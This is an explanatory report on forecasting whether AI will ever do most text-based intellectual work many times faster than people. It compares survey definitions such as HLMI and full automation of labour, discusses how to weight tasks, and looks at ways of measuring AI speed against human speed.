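# Will AI ever do most intellectual work many times faster than people? Estimating the probability of "never"

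## What exactly is being asked?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that do work for which people use their minds. The systems that do the widest range of such work today are large language models, programs that read and write text. A language model handles text in tokens, pieces that average about three quarters of an English word. To answer a request, it uses the text so far to calculate a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A 900-word memo takes about 1,200 of these rounds, and more if the model first writes out its working, as many current models do. A model can often write a page faster than a person can read it, though the page may not be good.

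This report estimates the probability that no AI system will ever perform most text-based intellectual tasks at many times human speed. AI forecasters mostly argue about when a level of ability will arrive, and less often about whether it ever will. No published survey seems to have included this exact question, so most of the evidence comes from similar questions, and small differences in wording matter a good deal.

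### The words of the claim

"AI" means any artificial system, whatever it runs on. The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, proposed measuring intelligence wholly by behaviour, and allowed that an AI need not be a computer in the usual sense. On that approach, it doesn't matter whether a machine understands what it writes, and a working simulation of a human brain would count as AI. A person working with an AI assistant would not count, because the system has to do the task unaided.

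A text-based intellectual task is mental work whose inputs and outputs can be written as text, such as analysing accounts, writing a program, drafting a contract or proving a theorem. Deciding whether AI does "most" of these tasks requires a list of them and a way to count them. The speed multiple is the time a competent person needs for a task divided by the time AI needs to deliver an acceptable result. If a lawyer needs five hours to draft a contract and a model needs fifteen minutes, the multiple is 20.

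Chalmers treats intelligence and speed as independent, and the claim involves both. A machine of ordinary professional ability that worked fifty times faster than professionals would make the claim false, but a machine smarter than any human that took a month to write each memo would not.

The threshold is the point at which AI can do most of these tasks at many times human speed. "Never" means AI does not reach the threshold in any future year.

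### Four distinctions

Suppose a model could draft a will as well as a solicitor in two minutes, but the law still reserved the job for solicitors. The model's ability would count towards the threshold even if it had no customers. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues made the same distinction in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, their October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. When they asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, they told respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption."

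The delay between AI being able to do work and actually doing it could be long. *My AI Opinions*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, defines the "diffusion gap" as the time between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of them. The essay gives a 50% chance that this gap will be less than ten years, and notes that personal computers took about twenty to spread through most jobs. But people who seem to disagree about the economy may really disagree about AI's ability. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared US workers with staff at the AI company Anthropic. Only 5% of the workers, but more than half of the staff, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by 2030. People who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this link was very similar in both groups.

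"Not by 2100" is a much weaker claim than "never". Grace and colleagues also asked some respondents about the full automation of labour, when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The combined answers gave a 50% chance of this by 2116. Someone who shared that forecast would bet against full automation by 2100 but still think it more likely than not to happen eventually. In a newer round of the same survey, with answers from December 2024, the date was 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. That makes full automation by 2100 slightly more likely than not, but the respondents' probability of "never" may not have changed.

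Several AI systems may share the work. *My AI Opinions* sets a standard of AI obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields, and lets one system meet it in physics and a different one in music. The same allowance applies here, so if one model handles contracts, another proofs and another accounts, they count together. The allowance makes little difference, because a simple program that passes each task to the right specialist would turn the collection into a single system.

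A calculation is most likely to go wrong by confusing an unconditional probability with one conditional on survival, which assumes that civilisation and its research continue without a permanent break. Grace and colleagues told respondents to the HLMI question to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", but gave no such instruction for full automation of labour. Chalmers argues that AI will come "absent defeaters". Defeaters are anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as disasters, disinclination or active prevention. His condition excludes more than the survey's because it also rules out futures in which people can build AI but choose not to.

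Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of "never" is 4% if civilisation survives, and that there is a 10% chance civilisation ends for good before AI reaches the threshold. The unconditional chance of "never" is then 10% plus 4% of the remaining 90%, or 13.6%, which is more than three times the conditional figure. The claim as worded doesn't assume that civilisation survives, so the final answer has to be unconditional.

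### What a probability of "never" means

AI can reach the threshold for the first time only once, and nobody can work out a frequency from a single event that has not happened. The statistician David Spiegelhalter, in Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist*, discusses the same difficulty with a 70% chance of rain. Anyone can measure the temperature and compare it with the forecast, but there is no true 70% to measure, because it either rains or doesn't. He treats the number as a judgement based on knowledge and assumptions. He prefers to interpret it as meaning that today is one of the days to which the forecaster would give 70%, and that the forecaster expects rain on about seven in ten of them.

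A judgement of this sort is still better expressed as a number than as a word. Spiegelhalter recalls that in 1961 President Kennedy's military advisers gave a planned invasion of Cuba a 30% chance of success, but this became "a fair chance" in the report that reached the president.

A forecaster who gives probabilities for several dates is drawing a cumulative forecast curve. For each year, the curve shows the probability that the event will have happened by then, so it never falls. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), an early survey of experts, reported median estimates of a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075, which are two points on such a curve. The remaining 10% covers both "after 2075" and "never", and we can't separate the two using the reported figures.

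Let F(t) be the probability that AI has reached the threshold by year t. As t grows, F(t) climbs towards some final height, and

P(never) = 1 − (final height of F).

A curve that levels off at 93% leaves 7% for "never". But forecasters rarely draw the curve that far, and the people who process their answers may fill in the rest by assumption. Grace and colleagues collected three pairs of years and probabilities from each respondent, fitted a gamma distribution to each set, and averaged the fitted curves. The gamma distribution is a standard shape for waiting times, and its cumulative probability always climbs toward 100%. A respondent who privately gave "never" a 10% chance would still get such a curve. The method is reasonable for estimating the year of a 50% chance, which is what Grace and colleagues wanted. But the far end of their curve holds no information about "never", because choosing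 a gamma distribution set that probability to zero.

The nearer parts of these curves are unreliable too, because they depend on how the question is asked. Respondents put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away when Grace and colleagues gave them probabilities and asked for years, but 34 years away when given years and asked for probabilities. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, also reports that framing a question differently produces substantially different results. If the form of the question can double the estimated wait for the same event, readers need some care in treating an answer about HLMI or full automation as an answer about the threshold.

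### What could settle the question

Observation could disprove "never" but could not confirm it. The claim would be disproved if testers gave AI systems a fair sample of text-based tasks, timed them, checked the results, and found that the systems had done most of the tasks well at many times human speed. But if AI still falls short in 2100, or in the year 3000, it might succeed the year after. Even if a catastrophe made "never" true, nobody would be left to record it. A proof that no machine could do the work could confirm the claim.

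This makes it hard to judge forecasters fairly by their results. Suppose one forecaster gives "never" a 2% probability and another gives it 60%. If AI reaches the threshold in 2041, the forecaster who said 2% scores better. If AI never reaches it, there is no date at which either forecast can be scored. Forecasters who think "never" is likely therefore can't earn a good record on this question, even if they are right.

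Betting does not solve the problem. One long-standing way to measure how strongly a person believes something is to find the price at which they would bet on it. Alan Hájek, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*, points out that a bet on an unverifiable event cannot reveal a person's probability for it, since a sensible bettor also considers whether the prize will ever be paid. A bet on "never" has this flaw because there is no date on which it could be declared won.

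The philosopher Rudolf Carnap built systems of logic for calculating how far evidence supports a hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* explains that in those systems, a universal statement about an infinite universe gets zero support from any finite amount of evidence. "No AI in any future year" is a universal statement, so if the future has no end, it would get zero support from any number of centuries of failure. Many philosophers regard this as a fault in the systems, probably rightly, because laws of nature are universal too and evidence does seem to support them. A well-tested theory of why machines must fall short would be a good reason to believe in "never", even though a long run of failures could not prove it.

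Forecasts of dates can be publicly checked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026 in which the median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 AI would succeed four times out of five on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median year was 2028 for superforecasters (people with an unusually good record in forecasting contests) and 2037 for the public. Within a few years, AI's performance on these tasks will show that some of these groups forecast more accurately than others. That will help us judge whose opinion about "never" to trust, but it will be only indirect evidence about "never" itself.

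### Three hard cases

The claim that AI will never reach the threshold is false if AI reaches it once, even if the ability is later lost. For example, if systems pass the test in 2040, the claim is false even if a war in 2045 destroys the factories that make their chips and nobody manages to rebuild them. A low probability of "never" therefore doesn't imply that people in 2200 will have such machines.

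AI would also count as reaching the threshold if it did so after humans were gone. A disaster could kill everyone while automated laboratories kept running and the machines in them kept improving. Records of how long tasks took people would still allow the comparison, and Chalmers, too, includes artificial systems and "our successors" among the possible builders of later machines. So human extinction makes "never" true only if no machines continue the work. AI that another civilisation builds does not count, since otherwise the question would be about aliens.

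The last case is a system that works at a price nobody would pay. Suppose it finishes a legal brief in seconds but uses ten million dollars' worth of electricity. It would fail the test for HLMI, which requires machines to do the work more cheaply than people. It passes here because the threshold covers only quality and speed. But the system must exist and have done a fair sample of the work. If nobody builds it because of the cost, AI has not reached the threshold.

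The full-automation question is looser on this last point because it counts machines that "could be built". If people knew how to build the system but refused to, the condition would already be met, so a decision not to build could not lead to "never".

### Three routes to "never"

Chalmers remarks in a footnote that someone who has the capacity to do a thing, enough motivation and reasonably favourable circumstances will do it. Turned round, the remark gives a list of the ways in which AI could fail to reach the threshold for good:

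- A lasting barrier: the capacity is missing, because something in physics, in the nature of the tasks or in the supply of resources keeps machines below the threshold however long people try.
- A lasting decision not to build: people could do it and do not, whether through a ban that holds or through a loss of interest that no later generation reverses.
- A permanent end: humanity dies out, or technological civilisation collapses and never recovers, before AI reaches the threshold.

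The categories can overlap. Chalmers notes that a shortage of resources could count either as a missing capacity or as bad circumstances. Each route leads to "never" only if the obstacle is permanent. A technical dead end that lasts eighty years only delays the threshold, as does a treaty that holds for a century or a nuclear war after which industry takes three hundred years to recover.

The number of routes to "never" also isn't evidence of how likely "never" is. Someone with no evidence might divide belief evenly between "ever" and "never", and give "never" a 50% chance. Someone equally ignorant might divide it evenly between success and the three routes to "never", and give "never" a 75% chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the same problem with a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. If belief is spread evenly over the length of the side, the chance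 that a cube's side is under half a foot is 1/2. If it is spread evenly over the area of a face, the chance is 1/4, and if it is spread evenly over the volume, the chance is 1/8.

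## Which tasks count as intellectual work, and how many are "most"?

Forecasters have asked about several events that resemble the threshold. Most require AI to do much more than most text-based tasks, but one version of one of them requires less. A forecast of any of these events is only useful here if we know whether the event requires more or less than the threshold.

### Five definitions compared

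The definitions of HLMI and full automation of labour go back to a 2016 survey of 352 researchers, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The "every task" of HLMI includes physical work such as folding laundry and wiring a house. The 2023 wording, which Grace and colleagues quote, makes an exception only where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. Both definitions are much stricter than the threshold. If machines never learned to nurse patients as well as people do, neither HLMI nor full automation would happen, but AI could still do most text-based tasks.

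AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI about as versatile as a person. In 2023 the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested replacing this single level with a scale. On his scale, a system is a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task. A one-month AGI, for example, beats experts who have a month per task. His definition covers about the same range of work as the threshold but sets a higher standard, because the threshold requires only an acceptable result. A one-minute AGI would still be easier to build than a system that meets the threshold, since a lot of intellectual work takes longer than a minute, but a one-month AGI would be harder in almost every respect. Ngo's definition doesn't require the AI to be fast. It limits only the experts' time, so a system that took a year to beat a month of expert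 work would still be a one-month AGI.

Scott Alexander's *My AI Opinions* defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. This is stricter than "most intellectual work" because 90% is well above what "most" requires and because it counts whole jobs rather than tasks. An AI that could do 70% of the tasks in every job might not be able to do a single job from start to finish.

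The Forecasting Research Institute asks its panel about AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. AI that only matched the average accountant, lawyer and programmer would fall short of that standard, but it could still meet this report's threshold if it was fast enough.

None of the five definitions sets a speed for the AI, so in principle a machine could meet any of them and still be too slow to reach the threshold. But if HLMI would in practice also be fast, AI would reach the threshold in every future that contains HLMI. The chance that AI never reaches the threshold could then be no higher than the chance that it never reaches HLMI. A forecast for HLMI, the harder event, would therefore give an upper limit on "never", though it would be a poor guide to the date.

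### How far the wording moves the dates

In the 2023 survey, the combined answers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, 69 years before the 2116 date for full automation of labour. The survey randomly assigned each respondent one of the two questions, so the two groups should have held similar views, and the difference must come mostly from the questions.

The gap has appeared in every round of the survey. Researchers answered the newest round in December 2024. AI Impacts announced it in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and Portfolio reports its dates.

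| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Respondents put HLMI decades before full automation of labor, which is odd given what "task" was meant to cover. *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a post on the forum LessWrong by someone who worked at AI Impacts during two of the surveys, says Katja Grace meant the word to be so general that a whole occupation would count as one complicated task. Machines that can do every task could then do every occupation, so HLMI could not come first. The two groups of respondents disagreed much less about the earliest plausible dates. In 2023 they gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and of full automation by 2037.

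Grace and colleagues write that they do not know the cause. They suggest that respondents who expected a disaster may have given later dates for full automation because only the HLMI group had to assume undisrupted science. According to the LessWrong post, this probably doesn't explain much. It would require most respondents to have read the wording very closely, and the HLMI dates are so near that a nuclear war or a terrible pandemic before then is not particularly likely.

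Some respondents may have forecast adoption, although the survey told both groups to think only about feasibility. "Full automation of labour" sounds like something that happens in workplaces, and even specialists have misread it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes it as requiring "economic deployment" as well as capability. Respondents who made the same mistake would have been forecasting that employers would keep people for fifty years or more in jobs that machines could do better and more cheaply. That seems unlikely, but nobody answered both questions, so nobody had to justify such a long gap.

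Respondents' other answers count against another possible explanation, that they took "tasks" to mean mental work and "occupations" to include manual work. Before the HLMI question, each respondent estimated dates for four tasks from a list of 39, which included laundry and house wiring. Respondents in 2023 expected machines to be able to wire a new home in 17 years, sooner than they could research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper (19 years) or prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal (22 years). When the full-automation group named occupations likely to be among the last automated, computer and mathematical work was the most common category. They had just answered a question about AI researchers, which may have prompted this answer, but they don't seem to have thought of manual work as the main obstacle.

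The examples probably influenced the answers. The full-automation group was first asked about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and expected surgeons and AI researchers to be automated later than any of the 39 tasks. People who have just imagined replacing a surgeon may well give a later date for replacing all workers.

The post's best guess is that the gap has to do with how people picture a "task". They may think of something narrow and well specified, while a job also includes broad responsibilities that nobody has written down. A comment under the post suggests that automating all labour would amount to AI taking over, because it would include the work of managers and political leaders, and that some respondents may choose remote dates to avoid admitting this could happen. But "every task" includes managers' decisions too, so this explains the gap only if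 the word "labour" makes respondents think of a takeover and "task" does not.

The later dates are less reliable. Half the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, usually no more than 50 years ahead, so for them any date after 2100 is an extrapolation. The forecast still puts half its probability before 2116, so the post goes too far in rounding "by 2116" to "maybe never".

Forecasts of when AI will match people depend heavily on the share of tasks it must be able to do. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a 2018 survey of people at three AI conferences, which covered all the tasks that humans were then paid to do. The median respondent thought that machines could already do 21.5% of them, and would be able to do 40% in five years and 60% in ten. The median forecasts gave a 50% chance that AI could do 90% of the tasks in 25 years and 99%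 in 50 years. On those answers, AI would be able to do most paid tasks by 2028, but going from 90% to 99% would take 25 years, as long as reaching 90% in the first place. A forecast about "every task" therefore depends mainly on the hardest few per cent, which AI doesn't need to do to meet the threshold of "most".

People seem to change their answers when the question names a percentage, but adding the word "almost" may have little effect, perhaps because they don't notice it. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that asked when machines would be able to do "every or almost every task" that humans can currently do. Respondents gave a 50% chance by 2060, nearly the same as in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, which asked about every task.

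Some researchers think the event has already happened, if it is defined loosely enough. In October 2026, Cybernews polled 103 researchers about AGI, which it defined as a system able to do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, 22.3% said that AGI already exists. The poll was small, but its definition is closer to the threshold than HLMI is, except that it leaves out speed and "a wide range" of tasks may be less than "most".

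### Listing and weighing the tasks

Judging whether AI can do most tasks requires a list of tasks. Researchers often start from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes occupations and the tasks that make them up. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) drew more than 6,000 text-based tasks from it and collected over 60,000 evaluations of AI's work from experienced workers. They project that, if recent trends continue, the leading language models will be able to complete most text-based tasks at "minimally sufficient quality" with 88% to 97% success by 2030. This projection leaves out speed, but is otherwise closer to the threshold than any of the five definitions. However, they kept only tasks that a language model could address, so most of the tasks on their list may not amount to most text-based work.

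O\*NET rates how important and how frequent a task is but doesn't record how many hours it takes, so tasks are easier to count than to weight by time. The choice of measure can change whether AI is able to do "most" of a job. Suppose an analyst has ten text-based tasks in a forty-hour week, and AI can do eight of them. The other two, advising on unusual cases and working out what each client really wants, together take twenty hours. AI can then do 80% of the tasks but only half the work by hours, which falls short of "most". If the firm would have to pay $30 an hour for the eight tasks and $90 an hour for the other two, AI's share by wages is only 25%.

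A count also depends on where one task ends and the next begins. If the database split each of the eight easier tasks in two, AI's share would rise from 80% to 89% without any improvement in the AI. Splitting a task doesn't change the hours it takes. Weighting tasks by wages favors scarce skills and ignores unpaid work, such as a student's proof or a volunteer's program. Hours seem the best measure of how much intellectual work AI can do.

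But the hours have to come from a fixed period, because when machines take over a task, people spend less time on it and more on whatever the machines can't do. If the weights were updated as people's hours changed, AI's share might stay low forever, and "never" would come true only because of how the share was measured. Gruetzemacher and colleagues avoided this by asking about the tasks people were paid for at the time of the survey. A sensible choice for the threshold is the text-based work that people did around 2020, before language models took over much of it.

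Counting the hours that AI works can mislead in the opposite direction. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that in late 2026 OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 AI agent workdays for every human workday, so AI accounted for about 85% of all workdays. But an agent may get more or less done in a day than a person, so the figure doesn't measure the share of tasks AI could do.

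### How well, and how often

The same report describes a six-level scale of automation for AI research, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Anthropic estimates that more than 90% of its work is at or above the fourth level, "AI collaborates". AI therefore has a substantial part in most of the work, but the threshold requires AI to do the work unaided, and the share at full autonomy could be far smaller.

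Quality standards vary just as widely. A memo that a manager would accept without enthusiasm could pass Mertens and colleagues' test, while the Forecasting Research Institute requires AI to do better than nine in ten professionals. The threshold is much nearer to the first standard, because it requires acceptable work and compares AI with a competent person. If it required AI to match the best expert in each field, most working professionals would fail it too.

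AI also has to succeed often enough. Researchers may count a task as done if the AI succeeds half the time, or require 80% or 99%. The Forecasting Research Institute's question about eight-hour software tasks used a threshold of four successes out of five. These differences grow when tasks depend on one another. Suppose the analyst's eight tasks depend on one another, so that all of them have to be right, and that failures are independent. If the AI succeeds at each task 50% of the time, it gets all eight right 0.4% of the time. At 80% per task it does so 17% of the time, and at 99% it does so 92% of the time.

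An average success rate can't show whether AI does "most" tasks reliably. Mertens and colleagues found average success above 70% by the third quarter of 2025, on tasks that take people about an hour and a half. AI could average 70% by always succeeding on seven tasks in ten and always failing on the rest. It would then do most of the tasks, whatever the required success rate. It could also average 70% by succeeding seven times in ten on every task. It would then do all of the tasks if the required rate were 50%, and none of them if it were 80%. Real systems are somewhere between these extremes.

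AI can be less reliable at tasks whose results are easy to check. If an AI writes working code half the time, it can run a good set of tests and try again after each failure, and on average it needs two attempts. A mistake in legal advice, however, may go unnoticed for years. Requiring a fixed success rate of 99% would be too strict for many jobs, because people don't reach it either. A fairer standard is that AI should succeed about as often as a competent person on the same task, which might mean 99% for copying figures into a tax return and much less for finding a proof.

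### Borderline cases

Negotiation by email counts as text-based work. It requires judging another person's intentions, but a human negotiator who works by email also has only the text to go on. If the other side refuses to deal with a machine, that isn't evidence that the machine negotiates badly. Under the HLMI wording, respondents should ignore advantages that come simply from being human, and the same rule makes sense here. If the parties meet for dinner to settle the last few points, that part of the negotiation is not text-based.

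Laboratory research combines work that can be done in writing, such as reading papers, designing experiments and interpreting data, with handling samples. If a technician can follow written instructions and send back written results, the scientist's part counts as text-based work. Some discoveries depend on a scientist at the bench noticing a smell or texture that a technician would not think to report, and that work does not count. HLMI would require machines to do the whole project, including the bench work.

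The hardest work to classify is work that depends on undocumented knowledge of a firm. An office manager with twenty years' experience may know which supplier pads its invoices and which director needs to hear bad news first. She can answer questions in ten seconds that an outsider, human or machine, could not answer at all. Excluding all such work would make the threshold much easier to reach, because a lot of office work depends on this knowledge. But it would be unfair to expect AI to know things that nobody has told it.

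A reasonable test would give the AI what a competent new employee would get, which is the firm's records and the chance to ask colleagues questions in writing. If the new employee could learn to do the work from those, the work counts as text-based. The task then includes learning how the firm works, which may take a person months. It would be misleading to measure human speed by a manager who answers in ten seconds, because she spent twenty years learning the answer.

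## How is the speed of AI compared with human speed?

A language model that writes 100 tokens per second is about 75 times as fast as a good typist. But if we count every passing thought as a full sentence, the model produces words no faster than a person thinks them. Comparisons of AI with people use at least four measures of speed. The token rate is the amount of text a model produces per second. Latency is the time a system takes to finish one task, and throughput is the number of tasks all its copies together finish per hour. Calendar time is how long a whole project takes, including waiting.

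The same system can be fast on one measure and slow on another. Suppose a firm runs 1,000 copies of a model, and each copy takes an hour to write a report, just as a person would. The model's latency is the same as the person's, but the copies' combined throughput is 1,000 times as high. If each report then waits a month for a client's approval, a project that needs only one report takes about as long as before.

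### Tokens per second

*Photons = Tokens* (2026) compares a model's token rate to power in physics, because watts measure energy per second and the token rate measures information processed per second. The token rate is easy to measure, but converting it to a multiple of human speed requires dividing it by a human rate, and there are several to choose from.

*What will GPT-2030 look like?*, a June 2023 forecast by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, includes some of these human rates. Skilled readers read about 300 words per minute, and speakers say about 160. Citing a 2016 study, the forecast puts thinking at about 380 words per minute, or about 4,200 if the abbreviated phrases people think in were expanded into full sentences. A fast typist writes perhaps one word per second, according to a comment on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a 2024 post by the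 AI researcher Ege Erdil.

The table converts these rates to tokens, counting four tokens for every three words, and compares each with a model that writes 100 tokens per second, or 360,000 per hour.

| Human activity | Words per minute | Tokens per hour | Model's speed as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing | 60 | 4,800 | 75 |
| Speaking | 160 | 12,800 | 28 |
| Reading | 300 | 24,000 | 15 |
| Thinking in flashes of words | 380 | 30,400 | 12 |
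| Thinking, spelled out in full sentences | 4,200 | 336,000 | 1.1 |

Doing a task involves more than any one of these activities. Someone who spends two hours on a 1,000-word memo types for only about 17 minutes, so typing twice as fast would save her about eight minutes. Reading speed also matters, because once a model writes much faster than its user can read, extra speed helps the user little. Steinhardt expected the practical benefits to diminish at around five times human thinking speed, which was also his median forecast for 2030. Reading speed matters less for a model that works alone for hours, because nobody reads most of what it writes.

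Comparing hardware gives much larger numbers. *How smart could a superintelligence get?* contrasts transistors, which switch billions of times per second, with neurons, which fire at most a hundred times per second. Erdil argues that this ratio is a poor guide to thinking speed, because one tick of a chip's clock doesn't complete a useful step of thought. A language model computes each token with a long series of matrix multiplications. On the chip he examined, a multiplication that uses the hardware efficiently takes about 100 microseconds. A model with 100 layers needs about 200 of them in a row, which takes 20 milliseconds per token, so it can write about 50 tokens per second. The chip can work on many users' requests during those 20 milliseconds, but it can't start the next token of an answer until it has finished the previous one.

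Erdil also denies that the language models of early 2024 thought faster than people in any meaningful sense. He uses an estimate that the human brain does about 10^15 arithmetic operations per second, which would be enough to run those models at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second. But this compares computing power, and the threshold depends on results. A pocket calculator, for example, multiplies faster than a person despite doing far less computing than a brain.

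### Converting tokens into hours of thought

Forecasters sometimes estimate how much human work a model's output is worth by converting tokens into hours of thought. Steinhardt starts from a thinking speed of 380 words per minute, which he converts to 500 tokens per minute, or 30,000 per hour. He calculates that the computing power used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could have run the finished model for 900 billion tokens, which he equates with about 3,400 years of human work, with each year counted as thinking day and night. In working years of 2,000 hours, the total is 15,000 years. It rises to 45,000 working years if people think at 10,000 tokens per hour, a round figure somewhat below the rate of speech.

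There is little reason to prefer any of these rates. Steinhardt chose 380 because most of the human rates he found fall between 300 and 400 words per minute. But those rates include reading and listening, which show how fast people take in language, not how fast they solve problems. He admits that the comparison with models "isn't apples-to-apples". A model's output is often finished writing, such as code or an argument with references, which a person would produce far more slowly. But models are wordy, so each of their words conveys less. He also suspects that a word takes more tokens than the usual ratio implies, perhaps as many as two.

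Much human thought may never become words. The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, in *machine learning futures 6* (2016), argues that people can compute far more than they can communicate, while computers can communicate their results about as fast as they calculate them. If he is right, the words in a person's head reflect a small but unknown fraction of the thinking behind them.

The main problem is that a person and a model may need different amounts of text to reach the same result. Even a perfect count of human thoughts would not solve this. An accountant may spot a wrong figure at a glance, while a model writes 3,000 tokens of working to find it. Models also differ from each other. Two models may both write 100 tokens per second, but if one needs 5,000 tokens to reach a correct answer and the other needs 50,000, the first takes 50 seconds and the second more than eight minutes.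 Steinhardt measured token rates by asking models to count upwards from one. That was a sensible test for his purpose, but counting takes almost no thought, so the results can't show how long a model needs for harder work.

### Timing a finished task

It is more reliable to time the whole task. Suppose a person needs two hours to write a memo of about 1,000 words. A model writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning and then 1,300 tokens for the memo itself. At 100 tokens per second, the 21,300 tokens take 213 seconds, or 3.55 minutes, so the speed multiple is

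120 / 3.55 ≈ 34.

The figure of 20,000 reasoning tokens comes from two hours of thought at 10,000 tokens per hour. At Steinhardt's rate of 30,000 per hour, the figure would be 60,000 and the multiple would fall to about 12. Testing a real model doesn't require choosing a rate, because the tester can let the model use as many tokens as the task requires and time how long it takes to produce an acceptable memo.

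If a person then spends 30 minutes reviewing the memo, the total rises to 33.55 minutes and the multiple falls to about 3.6. Even an infinitely fast model would only raise it to 4. Review can easily take this long. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, collected tasks from 44 occupations that take experts seven hours on average. Other professionals graded the results by ranking two or more pieces of work, which took over an hour per comparison. Checking a single piece would probably be quicker, but if a seven-hour task needs an hour of review, the multiple can't exceed seven.

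Failures take up time too. Patwardhan and colleagues consider a procedure in which an expert asks a model for the work, reviews it, tries again if it is unsatisfactory, and finally does the job by hand if no attempt is good enough. If the expert gives the model only one try, the expected time is

m + r + (1 − p)h,

where m is the model's time, r is the time for review, p is the chance that the result is acceptable, and h is the time the expert needs alone. If the model's memo is acceptable half the time, this comes to 3.55 + 30 + 60 = 93.55 minutes, and the multiple is only 1.3. If it is acceptable nine times out of ten, the multiple is 2.6.

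These low figures describe a person working with a model, but the threshold requires AI to do the task unaided. Human review should therefore count only if a person's memo would need it too, and then it should be added to both times. If a senior colleague would spend half an hour reviewing the memo whoever wrote it, the whole process takes 150 minutes with a human writer and 33.55 with a model, which is about 4.5 times as fast, though the writing itself is still 34 times as fast. If the model's memo needs review only because it is less trustworthy than a person's, the model hasn't matched the person's quality, so its speed doesn't matter yet.

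Time the model spends checking its own work does count. If checking doubled the number of tokens, the model's speed on the memo would halve to 17 times a person's. A second model could do the checking if its judgement were good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues trained an automated grader that agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time.

The comparison also needs a fixed standard for human speed. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) timed AI systems on 220 of the GDPval tasks and compared the results with work that experts had finished with and without AI. The experts who used AI spent about 23% less time. A similar saving on the memo would cut the model's multiple from 34 to 26, even though the model had not changed. People working without AI are a better standard, because their speed doesn't change with each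 new AI tool.

Zeinali and colleagues also found that when one model's work was at least as good as the assisted expert's, the model had taken about 84% less time. This figure leaves out the tasks where the model's work was worse, which may well be the ones it would have needed the most time to do properly.

Averaging speed multiples over several tasks can mislead too. Suppose a person needs an hour for each of two tasks, and AI does one 100 times as fast and the other at human speed. The average multiple is 50.5, but AI needs just over an hour to do both tasks, so it is only about twice as fast overall. The useful figure for the threshold is the share of the work on which AI reaches the required multiple, which here is half.

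### Why a million copies are not one fast mind

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described an AI whose only advantage over people is speed. *Speed superintelligence*, Pablo's entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises the definition as a system that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. Bostrom's simplest example, reproduced in *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), is a simulation of a human brain on fast hardware. The simulated brain could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon if it ran at 10,000 times human speed, and could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day at a million times.

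Bostrom distinguishes speed superintelligence from collective superintelligence, in which many smaller minds work together, and from quality superintelligence, which can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice. A million copies of a language model are a collective. Together they may do as much work in a given time as one mind that is a million times as fast, but they can't always do what that mind can.

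The difference between running a model faster and running more copies of it is clearest when each step of a task depends on the one before. Suppose a proof has 100 such steps, and one copy of a model takes a minute for each, or 100 minutes in total. A million copies would still need 100 minutes, because none of them can start step 58 without the result of step 57. A single copy that ran a million times as fast would finish in six milliseconds. It could also do a million separate proofs one after another in 100 minutes, as many as the million copies could do in that time.

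*Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for a 2014 reading group on Bostrom's book, lists three disadvantages of a collective compared with a comparable fast mind. The task has to divide into parts that members can do at the same time, the members lose time communicating, and no single member is as fast. In the notes' example, a person who ran at ten times normal speed would look up a fact on the internet ten times as fast, but ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one. A group can gain from its members' different knowledge, though a single fast mind could also try different approaches in turn. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Bostrom pointed out that the scientific community achieves things no individual could, yet nobody can hold a real-time conversation with it.

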